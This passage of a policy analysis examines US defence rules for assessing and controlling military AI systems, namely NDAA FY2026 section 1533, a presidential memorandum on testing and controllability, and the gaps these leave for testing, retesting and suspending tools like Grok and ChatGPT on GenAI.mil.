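In section 1533 of the defence authorization act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a team and a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security and the department's ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

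The timetable is slow compared with the purchases, since Grok and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil well before the deadline for the framework. The team was due by June 2026 and the framework by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws.

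The president's memorandum set faster deadlines. It requires testing and evaluation of national security AI, and gave officials 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for review. They need to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see what a system must do to pass. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the defence act also requires intelligence agencies to track the effectiveness and safety of their AI systems and to set testing standards based on risk.

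Public Citizen reads two memos from the White House budget office as requiring civilian agencies to stop using an AI system when they can't adequately reduce a foreseeable risk of severe harm. This requirement is close to the power of suspension described above. But an agency that uses Grok only to draft documents could argue that its use poses no such risk, and the president's memorandum leaves national security systems to a separate policy.

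| What assurance needs | Closest rule for defence | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the deployed version | Section 1533 assessments; testing under the president's memorandum | Whether testers examine each product as configured, including its image tools |
| Error rates in both directions | Section 1533 performance standards | Which error rates to report and how high they may be |
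| Retesting after updates | Government approval of a supplier's material changes | Whether approval requires a new test |
| Someone able to suspend use | The memorandum's requirement that systems be controllable | Who decides, and on what evidence |

Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid deployment and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could not waive section 1533, but it might be able to waive testing rules that the department wrote to carry it out. Hegseth also told the department's chief AI office to measure how quickly systems enter service and how much people use them. Under section 1533, the head of that office leads the assessment team, so an official judged partly on speed and use may also have to decide whether to delay a product.

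The president wants contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from quietly weakening a guardrail, but it could also delay an urgent repair. A contract could avoid much of that delay by allowing emergency fixes, with immediate notice to the government and a test soon afterwards.

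The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets this provision as aimed at suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the policies also cover reliability and controllability, so an agency could use the provision against a company that repeatedly failed to correct its guardrails, if test records showed the pattern.

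Congress may make such records easier to collect. A House Armed Services Committee draft for the 2027 defence act proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, along with a framework for deploying models quickly.
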